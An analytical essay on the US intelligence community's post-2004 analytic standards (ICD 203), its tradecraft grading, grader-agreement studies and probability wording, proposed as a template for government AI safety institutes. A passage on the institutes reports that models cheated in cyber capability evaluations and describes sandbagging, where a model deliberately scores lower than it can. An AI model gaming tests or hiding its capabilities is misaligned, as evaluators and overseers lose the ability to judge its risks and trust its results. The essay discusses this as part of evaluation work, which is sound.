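# Post-2004 Intelligence Analytic Standards as a Template for Government AI Risk Assessment

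## The 2004 reforms and the AI institutes

Analytic standards are written rules for how intelligence analysts reason from evidence and report their conclusions. The best-known set is American and grew out of the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 (the 2004 Act), which also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the country's intelligence agencies. In 2007 the ODNI issued the standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). They cover how analysts describe their sources, express doubt, weigh rival explanations and keep policy preferences out of their judgments. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI systems and advise officials on the risks, and the same standards might suit these institutes.

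### Estimates, and the estimate that failed

Intelligence agencies separate raw information, such as an informant's report, from analytic products, the finished reports in which analysts give officials their judgments. These range from the short articles the president receives each morning to the National Intelligence Estimate, which Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, describes as the intelligence community's most authoritative assessment of a subject. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts from many agencies, leads the drafting of each estimate. The agencies then debate the text, and any that disagree can record a dissent. The readers are the president, cabinet members, senior military officers and members of Congress, who usually have a decision to make. Most estimates stay secret, but ODNI publishes a related document, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the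 U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which covers the main threats to the country over roughly the next year.

*Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*, a RAND report by Treverton and Gabbard (2008), distinguishes puzzles from mysteries among the questions that reach analysts. A puzzle has an answer that somebody is hiding, such as whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A mystery concerns a future that depends on things yet to happen, so no information could settle it.

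The agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. In September 2002, during a debate about military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for an estimate of those programmes. The agencies had never produced one on the subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. The estimate was ready in October. In its *Key Judgments* (2002) the agencies stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them held that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to rebuild a nuclear capability after 1991. In its *Case Study* (2005), the presidential commission on the failure, usually called the WMD Commission, blamed thin collection and poor analysis.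 Analysts had reasonably guessed that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had before, but over time they came to treat the guess as fact and took contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. They relied on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile biological weapons facilities. They also did not tell their readers how little evidence supported the conclusions. The reforms therefore had to correct poor description of sources, unstated doubt, assumptions presented as facts, and neglect of other explanations.

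### What Congress required in 2004

Iraq was only part of the motive for the reforms. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces the creation of the ODNI to the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. *From Mandate to Results* (2024), by Thomas Fingar, the official who carried out the reforms of analysis, names both the attacks and the Iraq war as triggers. Three short sections of the Act deal with how analysts work. Their original wording is in the *United States Statutes at Large, Volume 118*. Congress has since changed some of it, for instance by adding a yearly survey on objectivity (*Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, as amended).

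In section 1017 Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'", in which a group attacks its own side's conclusions. Agencies had to do this only "as appropriate", Congress prescribed no method, and the one check was a report to the two congressional intelligence committees within 270 days. Still, the section went beyond the kind of dissent already found in the 2002 estimate, where the State Department's intelligence bureau had argued that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying, the main evidence for a nuclear programme, were far more likely parts for artillery rockets. Post-war investigators reached much the same conclusion. But a dissent appears only when some agency happens to disagree, whereas section 1017 makes someone responsible for ensuring that agencies challenge a conclusion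 even when they all share it.

Section 1019 is the longest of the three and did the most to shape what followed. The Director had to assign a person or office to ensure that finished products are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources, and in line with proper tradecraft, the profession's word for sound working method. This official may oversee analysis in general but may not take part in producing any particular report, so nobody grades their own work. Each year the official picks topics, reviews products on those topics in detail, and may draw lessons from them for training. By 1 December the Director reports the findings to Congress and to the heads of the agencies. Congress also set out what a review should ask:

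1. Did the analysts use all available sources of intelligence?
2. Did they properly describe the quality and reliability of those sources?
3. Did they properly express their uncertainty, or their confidence, in their judgments?
4. Did they properly distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments?
5. Did they include alternative analyses where appropriate?

None of the five covers whether the judgment turned out to be right, and accuracy is not among the qualities that the official must ensure. A reviewer could give full marks to a product whose main conclusion is false. There is a case for leaving accuracy out, because an analyst with poor evidence can reason well and still be wrong, and reviewers often read a report before anyone knows the outcome. But better marks on such reviews are not, by themselves, evidence of better judgment.

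Section 1020 addresses pressure on analysts. It required the Director to identify one person in the ODNI, now called the Analytic Ombuds, who could counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into problems of tradecraft, bias or politicization (bending analysis to suit a policy or political preference). As passed, the section covered only analysts inside the ODNI, although most analysts work at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other agencies. The ODNI narrowed that gap through ICD 203, which requires the head of every agency to designate someone with a similar role.

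The safeguard was a precaution, since nobody had shown that political pressure caused the Iraq error. A few months after the Act passed, the WMD Commission reported no evidence that it had, relying in part on the analysts, who all denied that politics had altered their judgments. The worry behind the safeguard remains. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee 2026) argues that firings and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to keep quiet.

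### From the Act to ICD 203

Fingar became the first deputy director of national intelligence for analysis in 2005. By his account, the Act set goals but did not explain how to reach them. He went outside the agencies to recruit Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, a diplomatic historian at Georgetown University, to run the office that would set and check standards. Under Tucker and her successor, the historian Richard Immerman, the office wrote criteria for evaluation, started a joint course for new analysts from all agencies, and reviewed every agency's work on selected topics. Michael McConnell, the second Director of National Intelligence, issued ICD 203 on 21 June 2007, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. The ODNI replaced that version in January 2015 and has made small amendments since.

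The newer text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), clearly draws on the statute. Its five main standards are the five qualities from section 1019. The last, tradecraft, has nine requirements. The first four repeat Congress's questions about sources, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives, some almost word for word. One of the other five calls for accurate judgments, which Congress had left out.

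Fingar calls most of the tradecraft requirements "essentially a repackaging of longstanding approaches and methods" that analysts already applied, consciously or not. If he is right, good practice was already the norm in 2002 and did not prevent the errors in the Iraq estimate. The reform added a common standard for judging analysis and someone to apply it. Even that met resistance, which in one of the largest agencies nearly defeated the joint training course. Fingar sent Congress a single set of results for the whole community and gave each agency its own results in private, to avoid comparisons that would cause resentment. This probably helped secure cooperation, but it left outsiders unable to see which agencies improved.

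Fingar thinks the products did get better. His evidence is mostly about trust. Analysts' morale and officials' confidence recovered, and President Bush told Fingar that he had restored the president's confidence too. However, readers can trust a report that is wrong. Fingar's essay also appeared in a special issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* whose contributors, according to its foreword, were generally advocates of the Act and included no critics.

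### The AI institutes

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports on their risks. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI tests leading models for skills that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and probes the safeguards that companies build in. It describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

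An international group of experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. The experts review the available research and mark where researchers disagree. The report is the closest thing in AI policy to an intelligence estimate, which also records dissents.

The institutes and the intelligence agencies face similar questions. Whether a given model can break into a given computer network is a puzzle that a good test can largely solve. Whether criminals will use next year's model to shut down hospitals is a mystery. Both also work with restricted evidence. Companies decide how much access to give to their models, and an institute may have to withhold details that would help an attacker. The models themselves can also mislead evaluators. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating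 by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also run experiments on detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging faces a problem the Iraq analysts would recognize. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that it is hiding its strength, so someone already sure of the danger can treat a low score as confirmation, just as they would a high one.

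An institute's customers are ministers and officials with policies to defend, and the pressure on it could favor either alarm or reassurance. It has reason to raise alarm because it owes its existence to politicians who think AI may be dangerous, and its budget may depend on their continuing to think so. The public is also likely to forgive a false warning sooner than a missed disaster. But an institute also has reason to reassure, because the same governments want investment and a strong industry at home, and because a company that dislikes the institute's findings can stop offering its models for testing. A government might even want alarm about a rival country's models and calm about its own. These motives do not show that any institute has slanted a report.

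### Likelihood, confidence and accuracy

Likelihood is how probable an event is. Confidence is how well supported a judgment is, which depends on the amount and reliability of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. Accuracy is how well judgments match what turns out to be true.

The 2002 estimate shows the difference between likelihood, confidence and accuracy. The agencies wrote that Iraq, "if left unchecked", would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. "Probably" states a likelihood. The forecast rested on most agencies' view that Iraq was already rebuilding its nuclear programme, which they held with "moderate confidence", a description of their evidence. Investigators found that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme, but nobody could check the accuracy of the forecast because the invasion meant that Iraq did not go unchecked. Similarly, a warning about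 an AI model can't be checked if the developer fixes the model in response. Single forecasts are hard to score in any case. When an analyst calls events 70 per cent likely, three in ten of them should fail to happen, so the quality of the probabilities can be judged only over many forecasts.

Did the standards make intelligence judgments more accurate, or only make the reports more uniform? If they did help analysts who piece together other people's secrets, would they also help institutes that run their own tests on a technology that changes within months?

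## The nine tradecraft standards and how reports are graded

ICD 203 covers every analytic product from every American intelligence agency. ODNI has amended the 2015 text twice. One amendment reorganized the ombuds's position. The other, which appears to date from June 2023, requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive yearly training in the standards. There is no public sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still included ICD 203 in April 2026. Curlee treated it as in force that July but warned that a Director can rewrite it.

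### Five standards, then nine

Four of the five analytic standards are short. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and not holding to an earlier judgment after events have changed. They must not shape an assessment to serve a policy. They must deliver it while the customer can still act on it. They must use all relevant available information, address important gaps, and work with the people who collect intelligence to fill them. The fifth standard requires analysts to apply the nine tradecraft standards, which contain nearly all the practical instruction.

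The ODNI requires all products to be consistent with the nine standards, but within them it uses the word "must" only for the wording of likelihood and confidence. It says analysts "should" do everything else, in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. A two-paragraph item on a breaking event can presumably meet the standards with much less analysis of alternatives than an estimate that took months.

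For each tradecraft standard, the table gives one sentence that fails it and one that passes. All the sentences are about Norland, an imaginary country that may be about to test a missile.

| Tradecraft standard | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources | "Reporting indicates that Norland has fuelled a missile." | "A port worker who saw the missile on 3 May, and who wants asylum, told us that crews had fuelled it." |
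| 2. Express and explain uncertainty | "Norland may test the missile." | "Norland will probably test the missile by June; our main doubt is whether its guidance system works." |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | "Norland's crews are hiding their work by fuelling at night." | "Satellites show no work by day; we assume that crews work at night, as they did in 2019." |
| 4. Analyse alternatives | "Other explanations are possible." | "The rocket may instead carry a weather satellite, but this is unlikely because military crews are preparing it." |
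| 5. Show relevance and implications | "The missile is 21 metres long." | "The missile could reach two American bases that have no defence against it." |
| 6. Argue clearly and logically | "Norland is short of fuel and will launch several missiles this week." | "Norland will probably launch only one missile, because it is short of fuel." |
| 7. Explain change or consistency | "Norland will probably test the missile by June." (A March report had called a test unlikely.) | "In March we judged a test unlikely; we now think it likely because crews have since fuelled the missile." |
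| 8. Make accurate judgments | "Norland could take further steps at some point." | "Norland will probably fire the missile into the northern sea before 30 June." |
| 9. Use visual information | "The sites lie 40 km north, 65 km east and 90 km south-east of the capital." | "The map shows the three sites and the area that a missile from each could reach." |

### Sources, assumptions, alternatives and changes of mind

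To meet the sourcing standard, analysts identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe whatever affects their quality. A separate directive, ICD 206, sets the form of these descriptions. The ODNI lists factors to consider, including the source's access to the facts, motives, possible bias, expertise and validation, the age of the information, and possible deception by an adversary. The ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, a short passage that weighs the evidence as a whole and identifies the sources most important to the main judgments. Without one, a reader who sees ten footnotes may not realize that most of them come from the same informant.

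The case of Curveball, the informant who lied about Iraq's weapons, is a good test of what the sourcing standard can achieve. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) recount in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that the only American intelligence official to have met him raised doubts about his credibility with the CIA. The deputy chief of the agency's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". The sourcing standard is meant to give readers that warning. But analysts can describe only the doubts that reach them, and a colleague who withholds a warning doesn't break any rule about how to write a report.

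A three-page CIA note that the White House released in July 2026 fails the standard outright. It claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat President Trump. Curlee points out that the note had no date, no authoring office, no source descriptors and none of the required language for likelihood. A note on Venezuela from the agency's analytic directorate, included in the same release, had all four.

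Analysts must also distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. The ODNI defines an assumption as a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an assumption is central to an argument or fills a gap in the evidence, analysts should state it and explain what it would mean for the judgment if the assumption were wrong. Where they can, they should also name signs that would change the judgment. In 2002, the key assumption was that Iraq was still hiding weapons. Analysts who followed this standard would have stated it and added that much of their case would collapse if Iraq had destroyed its stocks. But by then the actual analysts no longer saw it as an assumption. People can label only the assumptions they notice, so the standard needs an outside reader who asks how analysts know each claim they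 state as fact.

Stating a rival explanation makes hidden assumptions easier to notice. The ODNI wants analysts to weigh differing hypotheses systematically, especially when uncertainty is large, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have a great impact. For each alternative, they should discuss factors such as its assumptions, its likelihood or its implications for the United States, and name indicators that would make it more or less likely. Under section 1017 of the 2004 Act, a separate team could challenge the analysis. ICD 203 assigns this task to the report's own author, which makes it routine but also easy to do badly, because an author who has settled on an answer can choose a weak alternative and dismiss it. Indicators are harder to fake because an author who names one has committed to something that would count against the main judgment.

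Under the standard on changes of judgment, a product should state whether its main judgments match earlier ones, depart from them or are the first on the subject. An author who has changed position should explain which new information or different reasoning led to the change. The ODNI asks for brevity and warns against boilerplate, and daily crisis reports need to mention only changes. When two agencies differ significantly, analysts should tell the customer. The questions that Congress set for reviewers in 2004 include no counterpart to this standard.

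If a March report called a test unlikely and a May report calls it likely, an official needs to know whether Norland has done something or a new analyst has taken over the subject. Explaining the change can also expose a judgment that changed for political reasons, because its author will have no new evidence to cite. Gradual change, as on Iraq, is harder to catch because each analyst can honestly call the new report consistent with the last.

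The other standards cover how analysts express uncertainty, for which the ODNI prescribes specific wording, and whether a report is useful to its reader. A report should open with its main message and acknowledge significant evidence against its judgments. Analysts should not avoid a hard question for fear of being wrong. *Case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, criticizes the ODNI for listing customer relevance fifth of nine, on the sixth page of an eight-page document, because some readers may conclude that it is not a main concern. The newest standard, on visuals, came about in 2014, when President Obama began to receive his intelligence briefings on an iPad, according to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020), the record of a conference that the ODNI sponsored. The Cipher Brief piece finds the guidance on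 visuals thin and warns that a polished graphic can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports.

### How reviewers grade a report

The government began rating reports against tradecraft criteria in 2006, a year before the ODNI issued ICD 203, according to a National Intelligence University speaker at that conference. Each agency now reviews its own products, using the standards as the core criteria, and reports yearly to the ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. The deputy director also issues the rating criteria and runs the cross-agency review that Congress required. In that review, reviewers rate a sample of each agency's reports on each standard, using a four-point scale (National Intelligence University, 2024). *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that the acting Director, Bill Pulte, fired the head of the mission integration office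 in 2026, so these reviews may be in some doubt.

Reviewers use a rubric called the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards. For each standard, it contains a definition, brief instructions for four levels (poor, fair, good and excellent, scored 0 to 3) and about a page of further guidance (van Gelder, *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, 2019). Reviewers also write comments on their ratings. At the ODNI, two people evaluate each product independently and then discuss it, and a third checks the result, according to Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman.

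The item on accurate judgments is instead graded "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". As the labels suggest, a judgment is unclear if a reader can't tell what the analyst expects, conditioned if it depends on an "if", and unconditioned if it stands by itself. The item therefore grades how plainly an analyst commits to a judgment, not whether the judgment came true. The 2002 forecast of an Iraqi nuclear weapon would count as conditioned because it included "if left unchecked". The flat statement that Iraq had biological weapons was false, but it would apparently have been graded unconditioned, the top level.

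Reports are graded this way because, as the ODNI notes in the directive, clear wording lets someone assess their accuracy later, once the information is in. The Rating Scale does not include that later assessment. Australia's Office of National Intelligence, which borrowed much of the American framework, does include it in its process. Twice a year its analytic branches check whether their judgments still hold after a year, then defend their findings before a senior manager and a tradecraft team. The Australian speaker at the 2020 conference admitted that this is slow, keeps analysts from new work, and can leave them thinking that only a product's key judgments matter.

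Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, distinguishes three tests that intelligence services have used: whether a report met the standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle considers all three imperfect. American reviewers using the Rating Scale apply only the first test, even when they grade accuracy. Reports also don't include their grades. Rojas, in a paper on the website of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, observes that analysts tell readers the likelihood of their judgments and their confidence in them, but make no comparable effort to tell readers how rigorous the analysis was.

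### Whether graders agree

A grade is worth little if it depends on who gives it. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind the idea that ICD 203 improves analysis:

1. Different people can apply the standards consistently.
2. The standards capture the main elements of good reasoning.
3. Good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

High grades indicate better intelligence only if grading is consistent, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning is linked to accuracy. The researchers tested consistency directly, tested the second condition in part, and left the link to accuracy for later work.

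The researchers ran their first experiments in London and then a larger one in Melbourne. In both places the graders marked reports from an online platform that the University of Melbourne was developing with money from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the American intelligence community's research arm. Users of the platform had written the reports in answer to invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. The researchers used a lightly reworded Rating Scale and dropped the item on changes of judgment, because an invented problem has no earlier reports to compare with. The experiments therefore did not measure how well graders agree on that standard.

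They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between reports with the differences between graders of the same report. It is 1 when graders agree fully and near 0 when their disagreements are much larger than any real differences in quality. By convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or higher are good.

In London, 41 postgraduate students had half an hour to read the scale and then graded 27 reports, with three graders per report. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between graders, was 0.29. The researchers then recruited 36 other students to grade the 13 reports with the lowest agreement. These students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on marks for a practice report, then graded the real reports alone. The intraclass correlation was 0.61 for the ten reports that had three graders.

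That large apparent gain from a short exercise is uncertain because the sample was tiny. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.61 runs from about −0.10 to 0.89, so it includes both the untrained figure and no agreement at all. The average gap between two graders of the same report fell only from 5.4 to 4.1 points on a 24-point scale. The researchers call the effect of training on the reliability of individual graders negligible. The result also depends on how the marks are combined. When the researchers gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication, agreement was about 0 without the exercise and 0.49 with it. They did not know what method the ODNI uses. After the exercise, graders still disagreed substantially about three important criteria: the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the clarity of the argument.

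The London experiments also provide some evidence that the standards capture good reasoning. The researchers compared the students' marks with ratings by experienced evaluators who knew the problems well, and the correlation rose from 0.29 without the exercise to 0.61 with it. But the evaluators belonged to the team that was building the platform, and the researchers assumed that their average rating was close to the true quality of each report. The result shows only that the students' marks moved closer to the opinion of another group of readers, so a benchmark from outside the project would have made the evidence stronger.

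The Melbourne study is stronger. For *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues hired 15 people with experience of marking essays, all of whom held or were studying for a research degree in the humanities. After two hours of joint training, each graded the same 64 reports over four days. The report writers included members of the platform's development team, junior analysts from an intelligence organization and people who had answered Facebook advertisements.

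| Graders whose marks are averaged | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

Reliability rises down the table because averaging cancels out the graders' idiosyncrasies, not because larger groups agree more. If a single grader's reliability is *r*, a standard formula predicts that the average of *k* graders has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.37, this comes to about 0.63 for three graders and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the study found. The 0.90 therefore describes the average mark, and individual graders still disagree a good deal. Based on these results, the researchers advise using at least three graders and treating a single grader's verdict with extreme caution.

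Much of the noise came from the item on visual information. Without it, three graders reached a reliability of 0.76, about the same as six graders with it. Each of the first six items had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.53 with the rest, but the accuracy item's correlation was only 0.19. A report that described its sources and doubts well was not much more likely to get a good mark for accuracy, even though that item measured only how clear the report's judgments were.

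These numbers don't show how reliable the ODNI's own reviewers are. Professionals have years of practice with the scale, and the two who grade a product discuss it before a third person checks their work, whereas the researchers only averaged separate marks. These differences could raise agreement among professionals. But real reports concern problems without a known solution, and professional reviewers may have loyalties and preconceptions that humanities students lack, which could lower it. Marcoci and colleagues say they cannot tell in advance which effect is larger. They also point out that graders can agree and still be wrong about the quality of the reasoning.

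### Are the standards just common sense?

The most common complaint about ICD 203 is that it tells competent analysts what they already know. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal called the standards "fairly commonsensical but still mandatory" (quoted in Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman). Curlee and Feinberg find the underlying ideas in a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, whom many regard as the founder of American intelligence analysis. According to the conference record, the CIA had analytic standards as early as 1976, under George H. W. Bush. The critics are right about the history, as Fingar concedes.

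Defenders reply that writing the standards down matters. Robert Cardillo, a former senior ODNI official, argued that good tradecraft had been "much discussed but seldom formally documented", and a documented standard can be taught and checked. Curlee and Feinberg, despite their scorn, grant that agencies' products have become easier to compare. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman argue from their experiments that if the standards were plain common sense, educated readers would not have needed training to agree on whether a report met them. This is only partly convincing. Teachers all agree that an essay should have a clear argument, yet they give the same essay different marks. Poor agreement among graders shows that the standards are hard to apply, not that they are new.

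For anyone thinking of copying the system, its possible effect on analysts' behaviour is probably a bigger worry than its originality. The Melbourne graders complained that the scale made them reward the presence of a feature over its quality, so headings and obviously separated sections earned marks even when the analysis was weak. One said that a report could score highly without addressing the question. Another noticed that an analyst who gave a probability with no explanation got "fair", while one who tried to explain it and went wrong lost marks. Analysts who learn this will avoid explanations that they might get wrong. The conference record includes a similar fear that the standards had become a box-checking exercise, and the observation that managers often reward analysts for the number of products they publish.

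Loose standards are also easy to invoke against an unwelcome report. NOTUS reported in *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff* that the ODNI, under Director Gabbard, said a draft of its long-range Global Trends report violated tradecraft standards. The CIA has retracted 19 finished products, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, for failing standards of objectivity. Curlee maintains that the agency's director offered no evidence that they had failed. If trained graders working alone reach only 0.37, an announcement that a report violates the standards should persuade nobody unless the accuser shows which standard it failed and how several independent graders marked it.

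## Standard words for likelihood

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had worked on the text. A few days later, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he had taken it to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, and although they had approved the same sentence, their odds in favour of an attack ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

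Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix this with a chart. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but soon decided their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. For their second chart, they chose five levels of probability and then matched a phrase to each. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" 30 and "almost certainly not" 7, with margins of 5 to 12 points depending on the phrase. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it.

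Some offices pinned the chart to the wall, and some people laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that writing on speculative matters can convey only a general idea. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. Kent conceded this, adding "I am not reconciled; I deplore it", and gave up on an agreed vocabulary. American intelligence agencies had no compulsory vocabulary for likelihood until 2015.

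Vague wording can do serious damage. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. In their paper for President Kennedy, they replaced this figure with the phrase "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the paper expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

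### The trial of percentages in 1976

From January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, tried putting a percentage beside the judgments in selected reports, along with a letter, A, B or C, for analysts' confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the use of percentages to Daniel Graham, a DIA director who had worked under Kent, and to pressure from the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Ellsworth, who was tired of phrases like "it is believed".

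The agency then asked 750 readers for their opinion. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages and few liked the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and began to print a percentage for every major judgment in its intelligence notices. It continued to do so until at least August 1977, and probably for a couple of years more.

Marchio found no document that explains why the practice ended. The most likely reason is that its sponsors left: Ellsworth in January 1977 and Samuel Wilson, who had taken over the DIA during the trial, seven months later. Demand was also weaker than the survey suggested. A study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, published in April 1977, found little concern about the traditional words. Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices,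 blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track consistently whether its judgments came true. The lack of consistent tracking is the most serious of these problems, because it left the DIA knowing whether readers liked the numbers but unable to learn whether they were accurate.

### The American and British scales

Marchio reported that while revising ICD 203 in 2014, the ODNI proposed letting analysts choose between words and numbers. In the final version, the ODNI printed percentages beneath two rows of words and told analysts to use "one of the following sets of terms". It is unclear whether a percentage alone would satisfy that rule. Analysts who mix words from the two rows must add a disclaimer that the corresponding words mean the same thing.

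British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government set out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). It also has seven steps.

| ICD 203 terms | ICD 203 range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
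| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands touch, so every value from 1 to 99 per cent has a word, and a few boundary values, such as 20 per cent, have two. The British bands are separated by gaps of about five points, which add up to some 30 of the 100 points. The gaps presumably keep neighbouring words distinct, but an analyst who estimates a 22 per cent chance has to round up or down to find a word, and an exactly even chance has no British word.

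The British and American scales also use different words for the same probability. An American analyst who puts an event at 42 per cent writes "unlikely", while a British analyst with the same opinion writes "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying and is the kind of phrase Kent banned. The British and American AI institutes would have to agree on one scale to use in joint assessments.

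### What a band hides

Two analysts who put an event's probability at 56 and 79 per cent both write "likely" on the American scale. Suppose the event would cause £100 million of damage and a government could prevent the damage by spending £65 million now. The expected loss is £56 million on the first estimate and £79 million on the second, so the spending is worthwhile only on the second. An official who reads "likely" can't tell which estimate the analyst made. An analyst at 81 per cent must write "very likely", although that estimate is almost the same as 79 per cent.

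The loss of precision grows when a forecast has several steps. If an attack has three stages, each "likely" to succeed if the previous one has, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from about 17 per cent (0.55³) to about 51 per cent (0.80³). On the American scale, that runs from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance", and a reader given only the word "likely" for each stage cannot tell where in that range the attack falls. Many AI misuse scenarios have several steps like this, because the model has to give real help, the person has to act on it and the attack has to work.

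### Risks below 1 per cent

The American scale goes no lower than 1 per cent, so analysts have no word for a risk of 1 in 200 or 1 in 100,000. Calling both "remote" would overstate the first at least twofold and the second at least a thousandfold. The omission is odd, since the ODNI asks analysts to take particular care over alternatives when an improbable event could have a great impact. On the British scale, "remote chance" covers both risks, but it also covers a risk of 1 in 20.

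The omission hardly matters for a minor event, because a sensible official would ignore the risk at either figure. But if a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic would kill a million people, a 1 in 200 chance means 5,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 10. Governments might reasonably spend hundreds of times more to prevent the epidemic in the first case.

Small yearly risks also add up. If the yearly risk is *p*, the probability of at least one event in fifty years is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That is about 22 per cent for a yearly risk of 1 in 200, and about 0.05 per cent for 1 in 100,000. An official who read "remote" as 3 per cent, the middle of its band, would calculate a fifty-year risk of 78 per cent.

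Other organizations have handled very low probabilities differently. From 2005 the National Intelligence Council's estimates included a text box explaining their vocabulary, which included phrases such as "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. These phrases mark an event as important but don't indicate how probable it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, calls anything under 1 per cent "exceptionally unlikely". That is an improvement, but 1 in 200 and 1 in 100,000 still get the same label. Only a number, even a rough one such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", would separate them.

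### How readers understand the words

All these calculations assume that readers know the scale. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writers had in mind. The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups that differed only in how they could find out the official ranges.

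The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span the two covered. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 per cent, so a reader who took it to mean 1 to 15 per cent had an overlap of 10 points out of a total of 19 and scored 53 per cent.

| What the reader saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
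|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range on moving the mouse over them | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

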